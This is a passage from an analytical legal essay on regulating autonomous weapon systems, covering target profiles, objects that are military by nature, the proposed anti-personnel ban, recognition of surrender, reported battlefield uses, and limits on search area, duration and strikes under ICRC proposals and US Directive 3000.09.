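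Some proposals would add a second profile describing what the weapon should spare. The weapon would attack a vehicle unless it detected, for example, a medical emblem nearby. Article 36 objects that this reverses the presumption of civilian status, because civilians would have to make themselves recognisable to the machine. The weapon would also fail to recognise some protected things, such as an ambulance with mud over its emblem. And if fighters learned that an emblem stops certain weapons, they would have a reason to misuse it. Such a profile could still prevent some mistakes as an additional safeguard, but it cannot make up for a target profile that is too broad.

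### A class of objects and the particular object

Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object the weapon is about to hit. A user may know that rocket launchers are military by nature without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal character, and confirming that this is the object the weapon will strike. A user can decide the legal character of a class of objects before activation, but nobody can confirm the particular object until the weapon has found one.

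This creates a dilemma for the ICRC, which holds that people must make all the legal assessments when the weapon is activated. Sari reasons that if the law requires people to do all of the verification, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion that neither the ICRC nor most states accept. But if machines may do part of the verification, the ICRC cannot maintain that machines must never make legal assessments.

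The ICRC would probably answer that the machine only performs a technical task, which a person has judged adequate for the attack. Sari doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones so neatly. The separation seems tolerable for a tank, whose legal character mostly follows from its type, so the machine has little to do except recognise it. With the bus, the machine would also have to work out whether the army was still using it. Sari's argument therefore weakens the ICRC's general theory of human judgement more than it weakens the limit on objects.

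Two Israeli weapons show that the choice of target profile matters even within the category. The Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, compares each radar emission it detects with a stored library of enemy air-defence signals. The user defines the class of target by these emissions, so a match applies that definition almost directly. The manufacturer says the Harpy aborts its attack if the radar stops transmitting.

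The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that can recognise targets from camera images. The pilot normally assigns it a particular target, but Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area by itself for air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. It would rely on visual features it had learned to associate with them, which are only proxies for what makes the objects military. Both this weapon and the Harpy would comply with a rule that allows attacks only on objects that are military by nature, but the Harpy's user has better grounds for confidence that a match is a lawful target.

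### Hard cases

An abandoned tank is still military equipment, just as a military aircraft in a hangar is still a target according to the International Law Association's group. Destroying the tank offers an advantage if the enemy could recover it, but striking a burnt-out hulk gains nothing and may kill people who are stripping it for parts. A target profile based on engine heat would exclude the hulk, but it would also miss a working tank waiting in ambush with its engine off. A surrendering crew is a more serious problem, because the tank may give the same sensor readings as it did before the crew began to surrender. The limit on which objects may be attacked does not protect people in or beside a vehicle that is still a military objective.

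Military ambulances are the strongest counterexample to the idea that objects that are military by nature are easy to tell from protected ones. Some armies build ambulances on the same chassis as their troop carriers. A painted emblem may be the main visible difference, and an infrared sensor may not detect it. A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, which experts drew up at Harvard, lists military vehicles among the objectives by nature but expressly excludes medical transport. The ICRC counts armoured personnel carriers as military by nature, so a weapon whose target profile seems to comply with the rule could still attack ambulances. To avoid this, users would have to choose vehicle types that have no medical version, or be confident that no ambulances will enter the area.

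Soldiers who capture an enemy tank and drive it home risk an attack from their own side's autonomous weapons, because the tank still matches the target profile. To avoid this, something other than the profile must identify them as friendly. A tank on display in a museum may match the profile too, and its legal status can be compared to that of barracks. Dinstein holds that deserted barracks are still a military objective, while the International Law Association's group says that barracks housing refugees are not, unless their location or purpose makes them one. These views suggest that a new civilian function can change an object's nature, though standing empty does not. The museum's tank would then be a civilian object, and destroying it would in any case bring no military advantage. The user can prevent the mistake fairly easily by excluding the museum's address.

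A radar that serves both civil and military aviation may become a military objective through its use, so the limit would bar autonomous weapons from attacking it. A commander could still attack it with a missile aimed at its coordinates, after considering how its loss would affect airliners. The attacker loses little under the limit, because large air-traffic radars stay in one place and autonomy is most useful against targets that move or hide.

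The machine gun on an irregular force's pickup is military by nature, and the truck arguably becomes so once somebody bolts the gun on permanently. But fighters can remove the gun, and a sensor may fail to distinguish it from a load of pipes. The ICRC's warning about utility trucks applies too, so a cautious reading of the rule would exclude armed pickups.

It makes more sense to treat a civilian model of drone that carries a grenade as a weapon, like a missile, and therefore as military by nature, than as a civilian product that becomes a target only through use. Under the second, stricter reading, the rule would prevent an automatic gun from defending a base against a common form of attack. Farmers and news crews may fly the same model, so the gun's target profile should depend more on speed and heading than on shape. A mistake would destroy property rather than a vehicle with people in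 it, although falling bullets and wreckage could still hurt someone. The ICRC's wording allows either reading, so a treaty would need to specify which one applies.

### Disputes over the rule

Lawyers disagree on what "by nature" covers. The ICRC's examples are mostly weapons and the vehicles that carry them. Dinstein's list also includes arms factories, power plants that serve the military, main railway lines, major motorways, navigable rivers and the bridges of trunk roads. Most of the experts behind the Harvard manual thought that factories, roads, bridges and oil depots could temporarily become objectives by nature in the right circumstances. The ICRC replied that an inherent characteristic must be permanent, and that such objects can qualify only through location, purpose or use.

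A government that preferred Dinstein's list could therefore accept the ICRC's wording and still send autonomous weapons to look for railway bridges. Dinstein complains that the Protocol's abstract definition gives soldiers no workable test, and recommends combining it with a list of examples. For autonomous weapons, a closed list would be safer than an open one because the purpose is to stop users from stretching the category, but states would have to revise it as new kinds of weapon appeared.

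Destroying even an object on such a list must offer a definite military advantage at the time of the strike. Some members of the International Law Association's group thought that objects by nature might satisfy this condition almost automatically, but others disagreed. The condition matters more when the fighting is ending than in the middle of a battle, when destroying almost any working enemy tank helps. A weapon activated an hour before an army surrenders may find many tanks whose destruction no longer serves any military purpose. A user who follows the objects-by-nature rule has less to predict about each target but must still predict the course of the fighting.

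The rule would also affect armies and insurgents unequally. An army's tanks, radars and warships would be permitted targets, but insurgents in pickups would have hardly any equipment that qualified. The insurgents could lawfully use autonomous weapons against the army's tanks, while the army could not use them against the pickups. Governments that expect to fight irregular opponents therefore have good reason to dislike the rule.

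Supporters can reply that the army would keep its artillery, guided missiles and remotely piloted drones. The inequality also follows a real difference in risk, since irregular forces tend to use the same vehicles as the civilians around them. The first point is less convincing when the enemy jams communications, because a piloted drone may then be useless while an autonomous one could still fly. Under the rule, the army would then give up some military advantage to protect civilians.

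Opponents also argue that the rule is unnecessary because existing law already forbids the harmful uses, such as activating a weapon among civilian vehicles that are likely to trigger it. But states interpret existing law differently. According to Dinstein, a US naval handbook treats objects that sustain an enemy's capacity for war as legitimate targets, and gives the example of Confederate cotton, whose sale paid for arms in the American Civil War. Dinstein considers this far too broad. Limiting targets to a narrow list of objects that are military by nature would keep this dispute from affecting how autonomous weapons are programmed.

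The rule would also forbid some attacks that existing law allows. For example, an army that knows a convoy of requisitioned lorries is carrying ammunition along a desert road that no civilians use can now lawfully send an autonomous weapon to find and destroy it. The ICRC's rule would prohibit this, and the ICRC acknowledges that its proposals go beyond existing law. But under the rule, engineers would know years before a war which target profiles they may build, whereas existing law leaves much of that decision to the person who activates the weapon.

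## Whether people may be targets

The ICRC wants a separate ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to strike people directly, even though limiting autonomous weapons to tanks, warships and other objects that are military by nature would seem to protect people on foot already. Its proposed sentence on objects covers only use, so on its own it would still let states develop weapons that target people. A government might also argue that a rule about objects doesn't apply to enemy soldiers, who are lawful targets but not objects.

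In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to add the ban to the Geneva draft, which had no such ban. The ICRC's proposed text would prohibit developing or using weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It would also cover any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons", such as a drone that recognises human shapes through a camera.

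The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* of March 2024 contained an earlier version that would also have forbidden states to produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer these weapons. The 2026 text mentions only development and use, so a state could apparently buy them abroad and stockpile them.

### Why people are harder to classify than tanks

A tank is usually still a military objective an hour after someone activates an autonomous weapon, but a soldier can become protected within seconds, and a civilian can lose and regain protection in the same afternoon. The ICRC argues in its 2025 position paper that a person's legal position depends on status, conduct, intent and causality, which no general target profile can capture.

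It gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Someone who steals them for personal gain is still a protected civilian, while someone who steals them to help the enemy is taking a direct part in the fighting and may be attacked while doing so. A camera would record the same actions in both cases.

Visible weapons and uniforms are imperfect signs of who may lawfully be attacked. In *Targeting people* (2019), a paper for Article 36, Maya Brehm argues that detecting a firearm would not show that the person holding it is a lawful target, even in combination with clothing, gestures, height and location. Civilians carry guns in many civil wars. Military medics and chaplains wear uniforms, but attackers must spare them.

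The ICRC concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations. This does not rule out unusual situations in which the risk is low.

### Recognising surrender

Additional Protocol I protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. But states have never agreed on a single sign of surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium regard a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to negotiate. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle to raise both hands may also look much like one about to shoulder it and fire.

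*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) is the fullest study of the problem. Sparrow, a philosopher and founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), thinks a machine might find enemy soldiers fairly easily by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. It is much harder to tell that the soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up.

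Sparrow expected this difficulty to last for perhaps several decades, but computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, which weakens that part of his argument. That progress has done less to weaken his second point, that an observer has to work out what somebody intends because signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control. They also intend the enemy to notice, and they mean to make the sign so plain that missing it would be unreasonable.

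The observer must also consider whether the surrender is genuine. Pretending to surrender to gain an advantage is *perfidy*, which the law forbids, but it happens. If a drone spares everyone who raises their hands, fighters can raise theirs whenever it appears and pick up their rifles when it leaves. A drone designed to require stronger evidence of surrender will kill people who really are surrendering, and a better camera does not remove this trade-off.

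Human soldiers face the same trade-off, but they can shout an order, wait behind cover and take prisoners. A drone cannot take prisoners. Sparrow points out that soldiers who surrendered to a drone, with no enemy troops nearby to detain them, would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. An army that knew this might distrust every surrender to a machine.

Sparrow considers several remedies:

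- **Human approval of each attack** would deal with the problem, but the weapon would no longer be autonomous.
- **Attacking only people who are firing** would spare those who have surrendered. Troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever the weapon was near, which is lawful and would leave it with much less to do.
- **Surrender beacons**, which would send an agreed radio signal, might suit ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. It is hard to imagine every infantry soldier carrying one, let alone every insurgent. Anyone who lost theirs could not surrender unless the weapon recognised other signs too.
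- **Restricting the weapons to certain kinds of warfare** is the option he favours. Surrendering submarines and warships use signals that a machine might read, whereas infantry in cities or jungle are the hardest case.

His preferred remedy would have much the same effect as the ICRC's ban, but his reasoning would allow some exceptions. He distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", such as a heavy torpedo, from those on a "long leash", which search for hours. A torpedo can travel for up to forty minutes, and if the target ship surrenders in that time, sinking it is a tragedy but not a war crime, because the crew checked before firing that it had not surrendered. When a weapon searches for hours, nobody has checked whether the particular people it finds have surrendered. On this view, a soldier who released a fast, short-range weapon at a few fighters in plain sight would be acting much like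 a rifleman, though the ICRC's ban would still forbid it.

The ICRC says that only humans can reliably assess the context of a gesture, while Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a sufficiently sophisticated machine could not. Sparrow's position is safer, because a treaty justified by what machines cannot do would lose its justification if machines became able to do it.

### The wounded and the denial of quarter

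Wounded soldiers may be unable to make any sign. The ICRC describes some who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical help, which might look like an attack. The law protects them if their wounds leave them unable to defend themselves and they commit no hostile act. A badly wounded soldier who keeps shooting is still a lawful target, so detecting an injury would not be enough for a sensor to establish that a soldier is protected.

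The problem is worse when an army uses many weapons at once. Suppose a commander sends thirty small drones against thirty soldiers in a trench. The first ten drones kill some soldiers and disable others, and the remaining twenty go on looking for human shapes. If these drones cannot recognise the wounded, they will kill them too.

IHL prohibits *denial of quarter*, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The commander in this example gave no such order and may have hoped that some of the enemy would surrender. Sparrow says that whether the commander broke this rule depends on whether it forbids only the deliberate refusal of quarter or also requires commanders to preserve the enemy's opportunity to surrender. The ICRC says that using such weapons "may" violate the rule, depending on the circumstances, especially if armies use them in swarms.

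Nathan Wood, who opposes a general ban, concedes much of this in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He accepts that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant would be unlawful. Autonomous weapons therefore need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are *hors de combat*. Otherwise, their users must restrict them, for example to a single strike that cannot hit anyone wounded by an earlier one. This requirement would rule out the thirty drones but allow one.

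### Dignity and sensor data

The ethical objections based on agency and dignity would remain even if the weapon never struck the wrong person. Brehm considers them especially serious when the targets are people, because the decision to kill is fixed before anyone has considered the individual. She quotes a description of the victims as "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

Brehm also objects that target profiles could be unfair. Critics of American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men because of their behaviour or other characteristics, complained that men of military age received less protection than other civilians. A target profile could have the same bias, and people cannot change their sex or age to avoid matching it as easily as soldiers can take off a uniform.

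The comparison with mortar fire can also be made against the argument from dignity, since many people would find it odd to call death from a shell more dignified than death from a drone that checked for a uniform first. Brehm could answer that gunners aim at a place and have to find out who is there, whereas an autonomous weapon sorts people into those it will kill and those it will not. The difference is real, but it is hard to say why it should matter more than the number of people killed. The argument has the advantage that it does not depend on the current state of technology, but it will probably not persuade a government that thinks of war mainly in terms of casualties.

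### Police forces and armed groups

Weapons that armies develop for the battlefield may later be used elsewhere, including in policing. Under human rights law, police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Soldiers need not first try to arrest an enemy combatant, so a weapon that attacks anyone who matches a profile might sometimes be lawful in battle. The ICRC thinks that using such a weapon in policing would probably violate human rights law, because the officers who activated it could not judge whether force against each person was necessary.

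The ICRC also warns that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire or modify anti-personnel autonomous weapons. A ban could reduce the number of purpose-built weapons available to steal, copy or buy. The broader 2024 text would do this better because it would prohibit transfers and stockpiles. However, a ban could not stop someone from fitting an explosive to a commercial drone and adding software that recognises people.

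### The case for allowing them

Human soldiers make mistakes too, and some do not try very hard to find out whether an enemy has surrendered. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software meant to prevent a military robot from breaking the law. Sparrow summarises Arkin's position as being that robots need only be as good as actual human soldiers, and that replacing soldiers with better robots would save the lives of people who have surrendered. A frightened soldier may shoot first, but designers can make a robot wait because it has no life to protect.

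Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings. Heyns noted that human conduct is "not always a very high standard" and raised the possibility that states would one day have a duty to use robots that complied with the law better than people did.

Sparrow sets out two standards that are more demanding than Arkin's. Under one, a weapon must recognise surrender as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to do so. Under the other, it must be nearly perfect, because people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked. He does not choose between the three. Arkin's standard is sensible if the only aim is to reduce deaths, but applying it requires evidence that is very hard to collect. Nobody has reliable figures for how often soldiers miss a surrender, and tests with volunteers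 would not reproduce the fear and smoke of real combat.

Wood relies more on existing law, which requires people who surrender to make their intention clear, so the enemy does not have to guess it. He thinks machines can reliably recognise the usual signs, such as putting down weapons or raising hands, which also make people less dangerous. His evidence includes South Korean sentry guns, which he says are claimed to be able to demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it. But a sentry gun that watches a fixed strip of ground has an easier task than a drone searching a ruined town.

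Wood argues that when an attack may harm the wounded, the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. A pilot strafing a trench cannot see who is unconscious, and the law does not forbid all air attacks for that reason. Supporters of the ban can reply that an army should not gain more freedom to attack by choosing a weapon that detects less. Wood accepts that poor sensors should restrict where and when an army uses a weapon, but would set those restrictions case by case.

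Some battlefields contain few or no civilians. They may have left a trench line months ago, and soldiers in a war between states usually wear uniforms. This removes much of the risk to civilians, but wounded and surrendering soldiers are still there. Brehm also worries that emptying an area so that autonomous weapons can be used there would reverse the presumption that anyone who stays or returns is a civilian.

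Wood's most forceful example is an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work there, and the building is important enough that an attack killing all of them would be lawful. The attacker can use a bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or an armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone is expected to kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that using the drone is lawful, and even legally required, because it would kill fewer civilians.

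Critics would object that the drone shoots the cleaner deliberately, in a sense, while the bomb kills her incidentally. Wood answers that the machine has no intentions and that the commander is attacking the building in both cases. But the ICRC treats every strike as a separate attack, and on that view shooting the cleaner is an attack on a civilian. Whether the shooting is legal therefore depends on what counts as one attack. Wood chose figures that favour the drone, and an army would seldom know them so exactly. Still, a complete ban would leave this attacker with the bomb.

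Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, argue that the United States and its allies have a substantial interest in weapons that deliver lethal force while exposing fewer of their own troops, and that the law of war has never guaranteed a fair fight. Governments with that interest can object that the ban, like the limit on objects, goes beyond existing law. States can still adopt the ban by treaty, since they make treaties partly to change the law, but its supporters cannot dismiss every use against people as already illegal.

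### Reported uses against people

The best-known report comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. It described an offensive that began in March 2020, in which Turkish-backed forces of the Tripoli government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. According to the panel, the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator.

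The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 attacked anybody autonomously. Because it wrote "or", it is unclear which weapons struck which targets, and a weapon programmed to work without a link did not necessarily do so on a given day. The report also does not explicitly say that autonomous weapons killed anyone, as the American public broadcaster GPB pointed out. In context, the phrase about "significant casualties" seems to refer to losses among the Pantsir air-defence systems of Haftar's forces, though some readers took it to mean his soldiers.

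The manufacturer, STM, had advertised software that could respond to targets including vehicles and people. It later denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst quoted in Rešlová's case study, observed that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is used autonomously or controlled manually. Outsiders may therefore never learn what happened. Even if the reports of autonomous attacks are true, the attacks may have been lawful, because retreating soldiers who have not surrendered are still lawful targets.

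In June 2026, *New Scientist* reported a more direct claim, by the Ukrainian drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, about an experiment he said had taken place near Bakhmut about two years earlier. According to the summary by Сизов (2026) in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, the drones entered a set area, lost contact with their operators, then searched for targets and attacked by themselves. People later found dead Russian soldiers there and destroyed equipment, which included a lorry according to Toggweiler in *Ukraine*.

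If this is accurate, autonomous weapons have already killed soldiers. But the account, reported in ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), comes from a developer and relies partly on what people found afterwards. It also does not establish whether the drones' target profile represented people or only vehicles. Soldiers who died beside a lorry might have been the target, or the lorry might have been.

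Drone experts and Ukrainian officials examined the wreckage of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relayed a *New York Times* investigation. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall on its way to a petrol station and that its debris killed the three people. Ukraine believes the software chose the final target. Walla's *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026) adds that the drone carried a small Nvidia computer trained to recognise gas tanks.

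The evidence comes from one side in the war, but investigators had hardware to examine, whereas the Libya panel could not offer hardware from any particular autonomous strike. The ban on anti-personnel weapons would not have covered this drone, because its target profile apparently represented gas tanks. The limit to objects that are military by nature would have covered it, because a petrol station is not military by nature.

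### Crewed vehicles and other borderline cases

The ban would allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with four people inside. The target profile represents an object, since the tank would trigger the strike even if it were empty. This is a difficulty for the argument from dignity. Brehm acknowledges that many of her objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, and thinks a ban on targeting people would not be enough by itself.

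The legal argument gives a better reason to treat a tank differently from a soldier on foot. A tank crew can surrender, but Sparrow says that crews usually do so by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle. A machine might learn to recognise this distinctive sequence. A weapon that detects only engine heat or a radar outline would miss it, so its user would have to keep the time between activation and strike short, or know that the crew were still fighting.

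A **motorcycle with a rider** is harder to classify. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for rapid assaults, so an army might well want a weapon that attacks motorcycles. One test is whether the weapon would strike a parked motorcycle. If it needs the outline or body heat of a rider, its target profile represents a person and the ban applies. If it recognises only the machine, the manufacturer could say that it targets an object, even though nearly every moving motorcycle has somebody on it. The limit on objects would normally rule out such a weapon, because a motorcycle is not military by nature.

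The limit on objects helps less when the object is a rifle carried by a person. The ICRC counts enemy weapons as military by nature, so a manufacturer might claim that a drone which homes in on rifles targets only equipment, since it might also strike a rifle leaning against a wall. John Canning, an early American advocate of targeting weapons instead of people, imagined machines that would cut up rifles with diamond-tipped saws without hurting their owners. Sparrow replies that anything powerful enough to disable a weapon will usually endanger the person holding it. The ICRC's text ought to cover the drone, because when an army sends it against infantry, people will trigger its attacks. But this interpretation is a weak basis for a prohibition, and a treaty could simply state that a weapon somebody is carrying counts as part of that person.

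The last case is a **defensive system that people can set off by accident**. Suppose an automatic gun protects a base against small drones, and a paraglider flies slowly towards the base. The designers never meant the gun to fire at people. The ICRC's 2025 recommendation concerned weapons "designed or used to attack humans directly", which suggests that the ban would not cover such an accident. Under the ICRC's 2026 wording, the test is whether an army uses the weapon in such a way that people trigger it, which could cover accidents that the commander should have foreseen.

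On a sensible reading, one unforeseeable accident does not turn an air-defence gun into an anti-personnel weapon. The case is different if the commander knows that paragliders often cross the area and still leaves the gun on automatic, because hitting one is then foreseeable. ICRAC (2018) proposed that automatic defences should hold fire to allow a human decision until safety requires them to fire, and should never engage human targets autonomously. For the gun at the base, this would mean closing the airspace to paragliders, narrowing the target profile to exclude them, or giving a person control of the trigger.

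## Area, duration and number of strikes

A weapon that attacks only enemy radars may still kill people who live next to one. Restricting the targets does little to help the user predict who will be near them, or how that will change while the weapon searches. The ICRC therefore also wants a treaty to limit the geographical scope, duration and scale of each use, including the number of strikes. It has not proposed figures for any of these, and states have not agreed on any.

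### What each limit does

People who plan an attack have to rely on information about the target and its surroundings, and that information goes out of date. The ICRC says the information must be timely, and that commanders should keep collecting it up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Limiting the area of an attack reduces the ground planners have to know about, and limiting its duration reduces how old their information can become.

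The limits on area and duration depend on each other because people move. Suppose civilian vehicles near the search area travel at up to 50 kilometres an hour. If the weapon is active for six minutes, the user needs to know about traffic within 5 kilometres of the boundary, since vehicles further away cannot arrive in time. If it is active for three hours, a vehicle could come from 150 kilometres away. A small search area therefore offers much less assurance than it seems to if the weapon stays active for hours near an open road.

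A time limit is also harder for an enemy to defeat than a geographic boundary. The weapon needs only a clock to keep to a time limit, but it needs a position fix to stay inside a boundary, and false satellite signals can corrupt that fix. Fuel and gravity set the most dependable limits because a software update cannot change them.

A cap on the number of strikes, by contrast, has little effect on occasional, unrelated mistakes but limits the harm from an error that repeats. In the earlier example of a ten-hour mission among sixty civilian lookalikes, a cap of three strikes would reduce the expected number of wrongful strikes only from 1.2 to about 1.16 if each error were independent. If a flaw instead made the weapon misread every lookalike in 2% of missions, the same cap would reduce the worst outcome from about sixty wrongful strikes to three, and the expected number from 1.2 to 0.06. Nobody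 can be sure before a war which sort of error a weapon will make, so the cap serves as a precaution against repeated errors.

### A shell and a loitering munition

A sensor-fused artillery shell and an anti-radar loitering munition search on very different scales. The figures in this comparison are invented. Suppose a shell releases two submunitions above its target, and each scans up to 32,000 square metres, about four and a half football pitches, in the seconds it takes to fall. If the sensors find a matching vehicle, the submunition fires at it.

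Suppose another crew sends a Harpy, an Israeli munition that homes in on radar emissions, to search a 20-by-20-kilometre area for up to three hours. That area is 12,500 times as large as the one each of the shell's submunitions searches.

| | Sensor-fused shell | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 0.032 square km per submunition | 400 square km |
| Time from launch to last possible strike | A minute or two, mostly the shell's flight | Three hours |
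| Most strikes possible | Two | One |
| What the crew can know about the target | Roughly where it is, and often which group of vehicles it belongs to | The type of radar |
| What the crew can know about bystanders | Who was nearby a minute or two ago | Who usually lives or works near the places where radars might be |

Before firing the shell, a crew would normally have a report that enemy vehicles are at a certain spot. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 1.25 kilometres during a 90-second flight, so the crew needs a recent view of the roads within a little over a kilometre of that spot, which a small surveillance drone can provide. The crew still doesn't know which vehicle the submunitions will hit, but it can foresee every likely strike fairly well.

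The Harpy's crew cannot watch 400 square kilometres closely. It may be able to check each known fixed radar site before launch, but a mobile radar could stop beside a farmhouse or a school an hour later. The crew would have to judge that strike without knowing what was next to the radar.

The Harpy does better in other respects. It can strike only once, and few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, whereas a sensor that looks for vehicles may mistake a civilian lorry for a military one. The comparison therefore does not show that a long search is always worse than a short one. Even with a narrow target profile, however, a long-range weapon can endanger people near the target, and its user can reduce that risk only through better knowledge of the area or tighter limits.

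### What counts as one attack

The legal effect of these limits depends on how many attacks a single activation involves. Under Additional Protocol I, any act of violence against the enemy is an attack, even if it is defensive. By this definition, a single rifle shot is one attack, but it is unclear whether a weapon that hits six targets in three hours has carried out one attack or six.

The ICRC counts six attacks, since it treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins at activation. Two missiles fired together at one tank would be one attack, while one missile fired at each of two tanks would be two. To support starting at activation, the ICRC cites the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules normally reserved for attacks apply as soon as someone lays a mine.

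The ICRC also raises the possibility of treating everything that follows activation as a single attack, though it does not name anyone who holds this view. The view has some appeal because the commander makes only one decision, and soldiers would probably describe a night of strikes on an air-defence network as one operation.

Whether the whole mission or each strike counts as an attack matters most for proportionality. Suppose an enemy has six radars, five on empty hills and one on the roof of an apartment building, where a strike would probably kill fifteen residents. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander weighs the fifteen deaths against the loss of all six radars. If each strike is an attack, the commander weighs the deaths against what destroying the rooftop radar would contribute, so that strike could be disproportionate even if the mission as a whole would not be.

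Ten states, including the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, have said that an attacker should assess military advantage from the whole attack and not just from its separate parts. The American law of war manual states a similar position. These statements come close to the single-attack view, but they concern how to measure military advantage, not where an autonomous weapon's attack begins and ends.

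The ICRC accepts part of this, but says that an attack considered as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and that its strikes must be related, for example because they are meant to destroy one composite objective. Its example is a set of loitering munitions sent against radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system. The user may then assess the advantage of each strike in light of the larger attack, but each strike must still be proportionate. If the strikes are unrelated, the user has to consider the advantage of each one separately.

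In the case of the six radars, this compromise could lead to either answer. If the radar on the roof covers the only route that the attacker's aircraft can use, destroying it may be very valuable. If the other five cover the route and the one on the roof only watches the coast, fifteen deaths may well be excessive. The user also has to consider the order of the strikes, because the weapons may reach the radars in any order, and destroying the last one may bring little advantage once the others are gone.

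One reason to resist the single-attack view is that Additional Protocol I prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. If activating one weapon could combine every target in a search area into one attack, a commander could defeat much of that rule's purpose. The single-attack view would also make it easier to describe mistaken strikes on civilians as incidental harm, as in the earlier dispute over the drone and the cleaner.

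Attackers must do everything feasible to suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and this duty lasts throughout the attack, even if it takes nine hours. For the same reason, the ICRC says that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves. A commander could not set a generous time limit and then ignore news that refugees had entered the area if he or she could still recall the weapon.

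### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires testing to give sufficient confidence that weapons will complete engagements within a "timeframe and geographic area" consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. The directive sets no numerical limits on time or area.

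Before formal development of many autonomous weapons, three senior officials must check that the design meets this requirement. Three must also approve the weapon before the armed forces field it. A substantial change to its intended mission, targets or operating environment requires a new review, so a weapon approved for use at sea would probably need another before an army could use it in towns. Supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against objects such as incoming missiles are exempt from the senior review. The deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The waiver applies to the review, and its text does not refer to the general policy on time and area.

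Area and time also indirectly affect whether a weapon meets the directive's definition of "semi-autonomous". A weapon is semi-autonomous only if it engages individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Homing munitions that find their targets after launch can qualify if crews use tactics that maximize the likelihood that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

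A crew firing a sensor-fused shell at a tank formation it had located could therefore argue that a person had selected the targets, while a Harpy crew that knew only the type of radar could not. In effect, under American policy a small enough search over a short enough time can count as human selection, which is close to the reasoning behind the ICRC's limits. Just Security doubts that the department's classifications are precise enough for different kinds of target groups and for new uses of AI, and that precision would matter in deciding when a search counts as human selection.

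The directive's greatest weakness is that it measures the weapon against the commander's intentions. It guards against a drone that leaves its intended area or searches for too long. If a commander intends it to search 5,000 square kilometres for nine hours, a weapon that does so has complied, however little the commander knows about the area. Other parts of the directive require care and compliance with the law of war, and designers must account for risks to things that are not targets, but none of these provisions sets a maximum search area.

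Human Rights Watch (2023) similarly criticises the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", because neither the 2023 version nor the 2012 version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The department might reply that no single level would suit both a ship's gun and a drone. That is a fair defence of flexibility, but it gives outsiders little basis for assessing a particular use.

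The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, to review it every year afterwards. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives a deadline of early September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, or whether the wording on time and area has changed.

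Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order to warn against weakening the safeguards. He described the directive as ensuring that weapons are "geographically delimited in use", which slightly overstates the limit because the commander chooses the boundary. But the directive still requires the commander to choose one and engineers to build a weapon that stays within it, and a new version could drop both requirements.

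### Fixed ceilings or limits that vary

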